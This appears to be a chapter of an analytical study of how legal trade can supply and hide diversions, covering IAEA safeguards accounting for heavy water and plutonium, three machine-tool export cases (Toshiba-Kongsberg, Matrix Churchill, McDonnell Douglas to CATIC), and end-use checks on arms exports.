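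Norway's other large loss was a 1986 sale of 12.5 tons of heavy water to Romania. The Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* says that official Romanian records proved the water had gone on to India. Norway showed India the records but announced in 1992 that it had no legal way to get the water back. India denies ever importing heavy water secretly. By 1992 Norway had all but ended the trade, with a law that allowed only tiny amounts to leave the country for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

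India's own accounts also pointed to the imports. A 1988 report by the government's auditor put the country's heavy water production from 1978 through 1986 at about 190 tons. The Wisconsin Project, an American research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, compared this with the 600 tons that India's four uninspected reactors needed. The gap implied a large hidden supply, though it did not identify a seller. IAEA inspectors make the same kind of comparison for uranium and plutonium, with far better data.

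### How inspectors account for declared material

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify it. A government starts by listing its material and describing the design of each plant. The IAEA and the government then divide the plants into "material balance areas", and the operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area.

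At least once in each accounting period, normally about a year, the operator stops and measures what is there. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives the equation:

material unaccounted for = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 kilograms. If the operator measures 547, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

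If the material comes in sealed fuel assemblies or other countable items, the difference between the records and the count should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, some difference is normal because instruments err and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant that separates plutonium closes its material balance. For a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, that is 8 kilograms, and a theft of that size could be hidden within ordinary measurement error. The Canadian regulator had this weakness in mind in 1972.

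Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact, an inspector can normally rely on the last measurement of its contents. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, point out that a seal can reveal tampering but not prevent it, so inspectors sometimes remeasure material behind a seal that looks untouched. Inspectors also visit some plants at the same time, because an operator might otherwise borrow material from one to cover a shortage at another. They test the contents of containers because an operator might replace the material with lead shot.

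Two measures determine how intensively IAEA inspectors check nuclear material. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long the country would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The IAEA uses conversion times to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a theft.

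| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

An annual count may thus be enough for low-enriched uranium but comes much too late for plutonium metal.

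### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to test every item, so they draw a random sample. If a store should hold N items, d of them are missing or empty, and the inspector checks n, the chance of finding at least one of the bad ones is about

1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ

when n is small beside N. Each check has a chance of 1 − d/N of landing on a good item, and the inspector misses the theft only if every check does so.

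Suppose a store lists 1,000 cans of plutonium oxide, each with 1 kilogram of plutonium. A thief who wants a significant quantity must empty eight. An inspector who tests 100 cans at random has a 57% chance of finding at least one empty can, and must test 250 for a 90% chance. The IAEA uses an approximate formula to set sample sizes, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it calls for at most three more items than necessary.

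The example assumes that the list is complete, that all cans hold the same amount, that the thief cannot predict the sample or refill cans during the visit, and that the test always identifies an empty can. It also assumes that the thief empties as few cans as possible. Taking half the plutonium from 16 cans would raise the chance of detection to 80%, but only if the test can identify a half-empty can. If the thief took 1% from each of 800 cans, about four in five of the sampled cans would be short, but by an amount a quick test would probably miss.

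The volume of legal trade matters here, much as it did for Indonesian rubber. If the store grows to 2,000 cans and the inspector still tests 100, the chance of catching the same theft falls from 55% to 33%. Testing 200 cans brings it back to 55%, so even with good records, the number of checks has to grow with legal trade.

### Iraq's undeclared program

Inspectors who sample containers from a declared inventory cannot detect containers left off it. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the declared material was in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

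The IAEA already had the legal power to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and routine inspections were not designed to look for any. Trade in listed nuclear goods did not provide those grounds either. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's history, Iraq had put much of its effort into buying dual-use goods that the group's rules did not cover, and then building its own versions of trigger-list items.

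Legally supplied material could still be diverted to weapons. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and that was under inspection. It hoped to build a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the program, whereas inspections could at best have alerted others to it.

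The suppliers' group began meeting again and changed its rules in 1992. It added a list of dual-use goods, and its members agreed that if one of them had refused a sale, the others would consult it before approving the same sale. They also adopted the full-scope condition that France had once opposed, although they later made an exception for India.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's own reform was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether a country's declaration was correct. The protocol was meant to help them judge whether the declaration was also complete.

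A country that accepts the Additional Protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is present, and its manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. Rosenthal and colleagues call such sampling a powerful tool, because nuclear processing always releases tiny particles that a laboratory can use to identify the kind of process that produced them.

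The protocol also requires governments to report exports of specialized nuclear equipment and certain materials, including heavy water in large amounts, every three months. Each report gives the quantity, the destination and the intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing country to confirm what arrived. Under these rules, Norway would have reported 15 tons of heavy water for Germany within months of the 1983 flight, and the IAEA could have learned from Bonn that it never arrived. Inspectors can also look for reported imports that a country's own declaration does not explain.

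These reports do not cover most dual-use goods, so they would have missed many of Iraq's purchases. The protocol is also voluntary. According to an undated IAEA summary, 136 countries have one in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Countries have some incentive to accept it. If the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may allow itself more time to detect a diversion there, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

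### Supply, cover and access

Legal trade did more to supply India's weapons work than to hide it. Canada provided the reactor that made the plutonium for the 1974 test. Milhollin calculated that the diverted heavy water helped to start three more reactors, which together could produce almost 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. Genuine German and Norwegian papers helped to hide that diversion by making the cargo look routine at the airport in Oslo.

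Iraq's declared reactors supplied less of what its secret program used. They probably still gave the program some cover, because a country with a lawful nuclear research center has an innocent reason to train physicists and handle uranium.

Inspections tied to civil nuclear work helped elsewhere. When IAEA inspectors checked North Korea's first declaration in 1992, they found that it had not reported all its nuclear material. Canada's experts had likewise noticed the lightly used fuel at CIRUS years before the test, but Canada had no effective way to act on the warning short of ending its cooperation.

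Rosenthal and colleagues write that nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material, or misuse of a declared plant, under NPT safeguards. Countries that wanted weapons generally built secret sites instead. The lack of detected diversions could also mean that inspectors missed them. Iraq is better evidence, because inspectors there could eventually search the whole country, and they found the main weapons effort outside the declared inventory. This suggests that inspection discouraged diversion of declared material, at least until Iraq was desperate enough to try it in 1990.

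That protection covers only what a country has to declare. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and their agreements with the IAEA apply to particular plants and materials. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded these remained in peaceful use that year. The agency could draw no such conclusion about the reactors that make plutonium for their weapons.

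## Machine tools licensed to the Soviet Union, Iraq and China, 1981 to 2001

Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, but a machine tool looks the same whether it has cut parts for airliners or for fighters. Governments that allow exports of such machines to a rival country therefore rely on what the seller and buyer tell them about what the machine is, what it will make and where it will be installed. In three well-known cases, Toshiba Machine misdescribed what it was selling, Matrix Churchill allegedly misstated what its machines would be used for, and a Chinese buyer gave a false address for the machines it bought.

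Export controls on machine tools depend partly on the number of axes, the directions in which a computer can move the tool or the workpiece at the same time. A two-axis machine can make simple shapes, but propeller blades and many aircraft parts have complicated curves that call for five axes or more.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet propellers

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and had 16 members by 1987, according to a presidential statement from the Reagan Library (1987). *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty behind it. Members kept secret lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and all of them had to approve any exception for the sale of a sensitive item.

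Each government did its own licensing and policing, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the lists. In 1976 an American company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government at first refused, then agreed because France was already selling similar presses. CoCom still rejected the application because France had never admitted to its own sales.

CoCom's rules let members sell the Soviet Union milling machines with no more than two axes. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization with ties to the KGB went looking for machines that could cut large, quiet propellers, which make submarines harder to track. A small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, agreed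 to supply the computers to guide them. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Toshiba Machine told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's export controls, that it was selling a two-axis model to an electric power utility in Leningrad. MITI certified that the machine did not need a license, so it did not issue one. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company fitted the machines with two-axis controllers for export, planning to convert them in the Soviet Union, which it did with Kongsberg's help. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for simpler machines. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for another $10.7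 million, this time disguised as drilling machines.

Because two-axis machines were legal to sell, an official could detect the false application only by knowing what the machine could do. MITI had some clues. The model on the application did not appear in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. But MITI had only 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, and nobody checked that the machine exported was the one on the application. The court found that officials assumed applications were true except in special cases.

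The manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office exposed the scheme in December 1985 by writing to CoCom, reportedly after failing to get paid for keeping quiet. Pentagon officials maintained that they had instead pieced the sale together from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true, but the court's judgment supports the first. The court found that, after the manager's disclosure, the people involved agreed to destroy documents and give MITI a false report.

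The cover-up lasted more than a year. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Japan Export Control Violation Cases*, a history from a company that sells compliance software, that MITI interviewed those involved ten times and reported in March 1986 that it had no clear grounds for suspicion. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in an American intelligence journal, Japan denied the American allegations in 1986 and rejected them again that December, using information from Toshiba. In this account, Japan began to investigate only after the story reached the American press in spring 1987, and it admitted the violation within a few months.

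By then it was too late to prosecute the main sale. According to Hamamoto, the last nine-axis machine left Japan in June 1983, so the three-year limit on prosecution would have run out in June 1986, six months after the letter to CoCom. Prosecutors could bring charges only over some later deliveries Toshiba Machine had sent in summer 1984, after Soviet engineers complained about the machines. These were 12 cutter heads that cost about ¥23 million to make and software worth less than ¥1 million.

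In March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, or about $15,700, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. MITI had already barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company had resigned. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. The United States later imposed three years of trade sanctions.

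The military damage is disputed. A Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to counter the Soviet gains. But the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American authorities had contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

### Matrix Churchill and the minister's evidence

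In the Japanese case, officials believed a false application. In Britain, the question was whether officials had believed the applications at all.

Matrix Churchill was an English company that made lathes, which shape metal by spinning it against a cutting tool. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's `Iraqgate'* reports that Iraq's government secretly took over the company in the late 1980s. The later prosecution concerned two contracts. One, from the Chilean company Cardoen, was for machines that Iraq would use to make shell fuses. The other, directly from an Iraqi state enterprise, was for machines to make rocket launcher parts. Britain had licensed both exports on the basis of a stated civilian use.

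The government had reason to doubt such statements. Around the start of 1988, the Department of Trade and Industry froze export licenses worth £37 million after MI6, the foreign intelligence service, warned that the goods were going to Iraqi munitions factories. That January, Alan Clark, then a trade minister, met machine tool manufacturers, including Matrix Churchill's managing director, Paul Henderson. The sales later resumed. Customs officers began investigating only in 1990, when West German authorities passed on intelligence that Iraq was using Matrix Churchill's machines for military purposes. Prosecutors later alleged that sales still continued until six days before Iraq invaded Kuwait that August.

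Henderson and two colleagues went on trial in London in October 1992, accused of deceiving the government about what the machines were for. Clark then admitted in the witness box that he had given their trade a "nod and a wink", according to The Independent's *Shameful affair that exposed a secret world* (2001). The prosecution dropped the case on November 9, and all three men went free.

The government explained the next day, in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, that Clark's evidence contradicted a written statement from 1991 and an interview with customs in September 1992. The contradiction was fatal because the prosecution had to prove that the company had deceived the government. The applications might well have been false, but a company cannot easily deceive a government whose minister knew the truth and encouraged the sale.

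Prime Minister John Major ordered an inquiry under Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge. Clark changed his account again at the inquiry. According to The Independent, he strongly denied having tacitly encouraged manufacturers to break the rules, and also denied having seen the MI6 intelligence.

Scott's 1996 report found that knowledge within the government went well beyond one minister. Intelligence had linked Matrix Churchill's machines to Iraqi munitions plants before ministers approved further licenses, and Henderson had been passing information to British intelligence. Ministers had also relaxed the guidelines on sales to Iraq after its war with Iran ended in 1988, without telling Parliament. But Scott accepted that the official documents the defense obtained before the trial did not in themselves show that the three men were innocent. Because the trial collapsed, no jury decided whether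 they had lied.

Scott also called for a full review of export licensing. Harwood (1997), in *Emergency Reform*, credits the report with the first comprehensive legal analysis of the British system.

### McDonnell Douglas and the press at Nanchang

CoCom disbanded in March 1994. Its former members agreed to keep controlling five-axis machines, but they no longer had to notify one another before a sale. Two months later, the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas applied to export machine tools from a factory it was closing in Columbus, Ohio. The factory had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. The buyer was CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought equipment for both the military and civil aviation. Nineteen of the machines needed individual licenses. CATIC was supposed to use them to make parts for 40 airliners at a machining center in Beijing that did not yet exist.

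GAO found in 1996 that American officials had seen the danger and argued about it for three months. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the machines could make more parts than the 40 airliners required. In July 1994 the press reported that China would build only 20 of them. According to *Chapter 10* of the congressional Select Committee's final report (1999), informants had given the Pentagon a list of the Columbus machines on which an aircraft factory in Shenyang had circled the ones it wanted. The factory was not an approved location, and the list had reportedly come from the trash of a CATIC subsidiary in California.

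The Commerce Department considered the risk low, partly because McDonnell Douglas planned to station its own staff at the center. It made no pre-license check, since there was no building to visit. The day before Commerce approved the sale, the US embassy in Beijing reported in a cable that CATIC had not decided where to put the center. Defense officials told GAO that they never received the cable.

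Commerce issued the licenses on September 14, 1994, with 14 conditions. CATIC had to keep the machines in one place until the center was ready, and use them only for the airliners and related work for McDonnell Douglas. The company had to tell the government where the machines were, report any move, and inspect them regularly after CATIC installed them. Meters would record how long each machine ran, but some officials pointed out at the time that this would not show what it was making.

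McDonnell Douglas took an inventory of the licensed machines on March 24, 1995. Nine were at two sites in the port of Tianjin, four had not left the United States, and the other six were at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters, cruise missiles and motorcycles. CATIC assured McDonnell Douglas that the machines at Nanchang were still in their crates. But in August, McDonnell Douglas representatives visited Nanchang and found one of them, a large press for shaping sheet metal, partly assembled inside a new building. The press was too big to fit through any of the doors, so the factory must have put up the building around it.

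The government's response was slow. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licenses for the four machines still in the United States. Its enforcement office opened an investigation only in November 1995, after the Defense Department requested one. A senior official explained that Commerce could correct the problem by suspending or changing the licenses. Commerce did refuse to let the machines stay at Nanchang, and by August 1996 all six were at an airliner factory in Shanghai. GAO found that nobody had used them for military work.

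In 2001, TAL Industries, CATIC's California subsidiary, pleaded no contest to making false statements and paid a $1 million criminal fine. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity and Enters Plea* (2001), TAL also agreed to a $1.32 million civil penalty and lost its export privileges for ten years. CATIC and two other affiliates received five-year bans, all suspended on condition of good behavior. McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million that November, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001) calls the maximum for the alleged violations. In return, prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against the company.

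### How the fines compare with the sales

| Party | Value of the sale | Fines | Fines as a share of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | ¥4,125 million (nine-axis machines) | ¥2 million | 0.05% |
| Matrix Churchill executives | Not known | None | None |
| McDonnell Douglas (seller) | $5.4 million | $2.12 million | 39% |
| TAL Industries (for the buyer) | $5.4 million | $2.32 million | 43% |

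The $5.4 million also paid for furniture and equipment that needed no license, so the American fines were larger relative to the value of the licensed machines than to the full price. An appraiser had valued 31 of the machine tools, including all 19 licensed ones, at $3.5 million, less than the two companies' combined fines of $4.44 million.

The lost trade hurt Toshiba Machine far more than the fine did. King's College London puts the cost of the one-year export ban at over $100 million in revenue, not profit, which is several times the value of the illegal sales. MITI later lifted the ban for China. Still, the case fits the argument that a company with a lot of future business has more to fear from losing it than from court penalties.

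The prospect of future business can also make a seller reluctant to challenge its customer. McDonnell Douglas's airliner program in China was reportedly worth about $1 billion. In 1993 CATIC wrote that the purchase of the machines would have "a big influence" on the program. McDonnell Douglas dismissed this as a bargaining tactic, but a seller in that position may worry more about offending its customer than about a $2 million fine.

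These three cases help explain why some breaches are easier to prove than others. All three became famous because somebody raised the alarm, so they cannot show how often buyers diverted licensed machines or whether heavier fines would have stopped those buyers.

### Proving a breach by location

TAL had certified that the press would be held at a warehouse in Beijing, and gave the street address. The press went instead to Nanchang, more than 800 miles to the south. Prosecutors did not need to show what anyone had made with it or meant to make, which would have been difficult because the press had no electricity and had never made anything.

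McDonnell Douglas later asked permission to leave the machines at Nanchang to make parts for motorcycles and trainer aircraft. If the license had allowed any civilian use in China, CATIC could have given the same explanation, and prosecutors would have had to prove a military purpose. The Matrix Churchill prosecutors faced roughly this problem, because they had to argue about the purpose of the lathes rather than their location.

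License-free goods in the same sale made the evidence from Nanchang harder to interpret, a small-scale example of the camouflage effect. Most of the equipment from Columbus needed no license, and CATIC was free to sell it to the Nanchang factory, whose staff helped to pack the shipment in Ohio. The Select Committee found CATIC papers that referred to Nanchang's equipment but did not identify the items, so the papers alone did not prove that CATIC had promised Nanchang any of the six licensed machines. The licenses and the inventory resolved the ambiguity by establishing which machines should have been elsewhere.

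Knowing where exported machines are supposed to be is of little use unless someone can check. China objected to American post-shipment checks, so embassy officials did not visit Nanchang. GAO had warned in 1995 that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that such exports stayed away from sensitive Chinese users. In this case the diversion came to light through the seller's access, though accounts differ on how willingly McDonnell Douglas used it. Boeing (2001), which had by then taken over McDonnell Douglas, said that the company discovered the diversion and reported it. The U.S. Department of Commerce, announcing the indictment in 1999, said that the company was answering an inquiry from the department. Either way, the license had made the company responsible for knowing where the machines were.

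Relying on the seller fails if the seller is part of the scheme. Toshiba Machine's engineers knew what was in Leningrad because they had helped install it. Knowing the address would not have exposed the lie about the number of axes either. To detect that lie, MITI needed an engineer to examine the machine before it left Japan.

Proving a breach is also easier than proving who is guilty of it. Boeing said that McDonnell Douglas had done nothing wrong and that it paid only because a license holder is strictly liable for what others do. Commerce's enforcement chief said the same settlement held exporters accountable for their own misrepresentations. The false address was strong evidence against TAL, which had signed the certificate, but much weaker evidence that the American seller knew it was false.

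### When officials already knew

The Matrix Churchill trial suggests that a government that tolerates a sale will struggle to punish it later. The other two cases help show how far this pattern holds.

American officials had plenty of warnings about CATIC before they approved its purchase, yet TAL did not contest the charge against it. The officials suspected a diversion but had not agreed to one. Their doubts led them to set conditions, and nobody had told TAL that it could ignore the Beijing address. In Britain, by contrast, Clark's evidence suggested that a minister had accepted the use that the prosecution said the company had concealed.

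The McDonnell Douglas case was closer to the British one. Prosecutors accused the company of hiding that the airliner contract was under renegotiation. The company told GAO that the government knew the program might shrink, and the secretary of commerce had acknowledged the change in a letter to a Chinese official a month before the licenses were issued. But Defense officials had learned of the change from the press, and when they asked the company about it, they were assured that it had a firm contract for 40 aircraft. A jury would have had to decide which part of the government counted as deceived. Neither Boeing nor Commerce gave this question as the reason for dropping the charges, but it could have made a conviction harder to win.

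The Toshiba managers tried a weaker version of the defense. They said that they had not known the parts needed approval, that the rules were unclear and that European governments applied them more leniently. The court was not persuaded, and held it against the company that it had exploited MITI's trust. General laxity in applying the rules did not help the managers, because the officials who handled the application had believed what it said. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a memo in which a MITI official advised Toshiba Machine on ways around the CoCom rules, but the judgment does not mention such a memo. If the reports were accurate, the defendants might have had an argument much like the one that ended the trial in London.

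The conflict of interest behind such advice was institutional. In Japan, MITI alone decided on export licenses while also promoting trade. In Washington, the Commerce Department had pressed other agencies to approve the McDonnell Douglas sale quickly, and its enforcement office then waited six months to investigate. Officials who have argued for a sale have some reason not to look hard for signs that they were wrong. When officials are inconsistent about what they will allow, as American officials have been more recently over AI chips, they also give future defendants evidence for their defense.

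## Arms sales, end-user certificates and checks after delivery, 1990 to 2026

Most guns and missiles carry serial numbers, and some are later recovered from battlefields or crime scenes, so researchers can trace diverted weapons more easily than diverted machine tools. Some arms-exporting governments also check on weapons after delivery.

### Four routes out of legal trade

Authorized weapons reach the wrong hands in four main ways, and a license affects each of them differently.

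Some buyers get an export license with a forged end-user certificate. In 2000, UN investigators reported that UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under a UN embargo, had received Bulgarian arms in the late 1990s on certificates that falsely named Togo as the buyer. A licensing officer can prevent this by asking the named government whether it signed the certificate. After shipment, investigators who rely on a forged certificate will look for the weapons in a country that never had them.

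In an unauthorized retransfer, a real buyer passes the weapons on. The certificate is genuine, so authenticating it does not help. But the license identifies who must account for a missing weapon, and the seller can hold the buyer to the promise in the certificate.

Thieves may also take weapons from a buyer who meant to keep them. The seller can make secure storage a condition of the sale, and regular counts by serial number will reveal the loss.

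Finally, an enemy can capture weapons on the battlefield, and no promise from the buyer will prevent that. The seller can only weigh the risk before approving the sale, though its records may later help identify which buyer the captured weapons came from.

### The Blue Lantern checks

The United States exports weapons in two ways. In a foreign military sale, the American government sells to another government. In a direct commercial sale, a company sells under a license from the State Department. Both come with conditions on use and retransfer, but advance notices to Congress of large commercial sales usually stay private to protect market-sensitive information (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

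The State Department checks on commercial sales through its Blue Lantern program. Embassy staff do most of the checks, which can take place before State grants the license, before shipment or after delivery. They ask whether the buyer is genuine, ordered the goods and is keeping to the terms.

*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, covers fiscal year 2025. The department screens license applications against a watch list of about 295,000 names. That year it reviewed 173,514 matches and began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries, so nearly all matches passed without a check.

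State closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavorable. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that a foreign party refused to cooperate. In 29 cases, State had damaging information about a party or considered it unreliable. Officials could not confirm the order or its delivery in 20 cases, or the party's existence in nine. They found insecure storage in five. These counts add up to 118 for about 95 unfavorable cases, so some cases must have had more than one reason.

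An unfavorable rating can lead State to deny or return an application, remove a party from a license, add a name to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. It usually does not mean that State found diverted weapons. In fiscal year 2024, State rated 123 of 341 cases unfavorable, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* attributes only four to unauthorized re-export or retransfer. For fiscal year 2022, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* attributes the 67 unfavorable cases out of 226 to inconsistent applications and to foreign parties who did not respond or whose information contained discrepancies.

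### What the failure rate measures

Like Commerce, State picks cases that look suspicious, so its failure rate is a poor guide to the rate for arms exports in general. Suppose companies hold 20,000 licenses. Officials consider 1,000 of them risky, and 30% of these have something wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. If the officials check 350 risky licenses and 50 others, they will find problems in about 26% of the licenses they check, even though only about 2.5% of all 20,000 have problems.

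The published rate can also change even if buyers behave the same way. In South and Central Asia it rose from about 17% in fiscal 2024 to 50% in 2025, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. Neither region accounted for more than 7% of the checks State began in either year, so a few cases could produce swings of this size.

Firearms allow a rare comparison between two agencies that checked similar goods. In March 2020, the Commerce Department took over licensing exports of most nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms from the State Department. GAO found that State made 376 checks on firearms in fiscal years 2017 to 2019, or 1.2% of the applications it decided, and that 73% were favorable. Commerce made 310 checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, or 1.6% of its applications, and 92% were favorable.

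The difference probably arose because the two agencies checked different places. Africa was one of State's three main regions for checks, and 40% of the checks there were unfavorable. Commerce concentrated on Europe, the Americas and East Asia. State's figures also included fully automatic weapons, which stayed under its control. Buyers are unlikely to have become that much more reliable, since exports of these guns to 36 countries that the government later called high-risk rose by 60% over the same period, from $63 million to $101 million.

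It may also have mattered who did the checks. Of the 36 high-risk countries, 26 had no Commerce export control officer assigned. Commerce sent special agents on short trips or asked diplomats for help, including officers from its own trade promotion arm. The trade promotion officers made 14 of the firearms checks. In 11 of these, the officer was also responsible for recruiting local businesses to attend an American gun trade show. In two, the officer registered the buyer for the show while still completing the check.

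A random sample, like those nuclear inspectors draw, would give a better estimate of how often licensed weapons go missing. But even that estimate would be too low if the buyers who refuse visits are the ones whose weapons are missing.

### Golden Sentry and its unresolved cases

The Defense Department monitors government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry program. Golden Sentry has a stronger legal position than Blue Lantern because the buyer is a government that has signed an agreement with the United States on how it will use, store and transfer the weapons.

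Most weapons get only light monitoring. American military staff at an embassy must make at least one routine check each quarter, which they can do while visiting a base for another reason. The most sensitive items get enhanced monitoring. The DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages these sales, requires security assessments of the storage sites and an inventory by serial number, both of which staff carry out every year. One inventory showed that some night vision devices were missing. An official who inspected missiles told GAO that he always checked the container seals and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

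This is the kind of reconciliation that nuclear inspectors practice, but it depends on access. Some staff told GAO that fighting or host government restrictions kept them away from storage sites. By February 2023, the United States had sent Ukraine over $1.8 billion in weapons that required enhanced monitoring, according to a Pentagon estimate that the State Department OIG cites. Since 2022, governments in war zones have been able to count their own weapons and report the results. State suspended its routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine after the Russian invasion and likewise relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions, until limited site visits resumed in fiscal 2023.

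Counting weapons also cannot show how the buyer uses them. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect unauthorized use of the weapons.

The larger weakness is in the follow-up after someone finds a problem. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found 158 possible violations in a Pentagon database in February 2025, of which 53 were still open. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating them, had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. In one closed case, an adversary had reportedly obtained American equipment including an anti-tank missile. The database listed the missile's serial number, but the official responsible said he had not investigated. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that a terrorist organization had received an American military vehicle.

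Since 2019, State has reported three violations to Congress. It has sometimes imposed a real penalty, and in one case it paused security assistance to a country that had transferred equipment without permission. But GAO examined 12 incidents and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved while the incidents were under investigation. Stopping sales to an ally over every unproven allegation would be unreasonable, but buyers have little reason to fear losing future sales if investigations stay open for years while sales continue.

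A Defense Department official said that embassy staff might not even tell the State Department about poorly secured night vision devices because they worried about harming relations with the host country.

More weapons may soon fall outside Golden Sentry. In October 2025 the government shortened the list of items that can be sold only from government to government. Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025* says this will let customers buy more equipment directly from companies. Items that move to commercial sales will come under Blue Lantern, which checks a few hundred licenses a year and does not require an annual inventory.

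### Inspections by Germany and Switzerland

For decades, European governments relied mostly on the buyer's written promise. Germany introduced checks after delivery on July 8, 2015, according to its report to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The checks are selective and cover war weapons and certain firearms sold outside the EU, NATO and a few countries that Germany treats as equivalent. Germany told the OSCE, a European security organization, that it may require buyers of small arms to consent to such checks. German officials made the first such visit in 2017, to India.

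Getting the buyer's consent to inspections before the sale gives the seller some leverage. A government that then refuses to let inspectors in is breaking its own promise, and Germany's policy is to stop further deliveries until the buyer fixes the problem. But Germany cannot force an inspection, and the policy does not cover weapons Germany sold before 2015 without a right to inspect them.

In 2012 a Swiss hand grenade appeared in a photograph from the war in Syria. An official inquiry traced it to a batch that the United Arab Emirates had bought about eight years earlier and partly given to Jordan. Switzerland then began to require some buyers to accept inspections as well as promise not to re-export the weapons.

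In a later check, Swiss inspectors asked to see the 10 assault rifles and 30 submachine guns that Switzerland had sold to Lebanon. The Lebanese authorities could produce only nine of the 40, and Switzerland announced in 2019 that it would approve no more arms exports to Lebanon for the time being. A count was enough because Lebanon had agreed to account for every gun, so the inspectors did not have to find the other 31 or prove who had taken them.

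### Tracing the Islamic State's weapons

Inspectors who visit a licensed buyer look for the weapons listed in a record, but Conflict Armament Research, an organization based in Britain, starts with weapons that soldiers or police have recovered in a war. Its investigators photograph the weapons and note their serial numbers, factory marks and lot numbers. They then ask the manufacturer or its government who bought each item, and trace it forward from one known owner to the next.

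The organization's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) covers this work in Iraq and Syria from July 2014 to November 2017. Investigators documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition, most of which had come from China, Russia and Eastern Europe. The Islamic State had captured many of its weapons from Iraqi and Syrian government forces, but had obtained some by another route.

The United States and Saudi Arabia bought weapons and ammunition from EU countries in Eastern Europe and agreed not to pass them on without the seller's consent. The investigators concluded that both then supplied some of this equipment to Syrian opposition forces without permission. Some of it soon ended up with the Islamic State. In the fastest case, a Bulgarian factory sold an anti-tank missile to the US Army through an American company in December 2015. Iraqi police recovered its remains in Ramadi in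 February 2016, less than two months after it left the factory.

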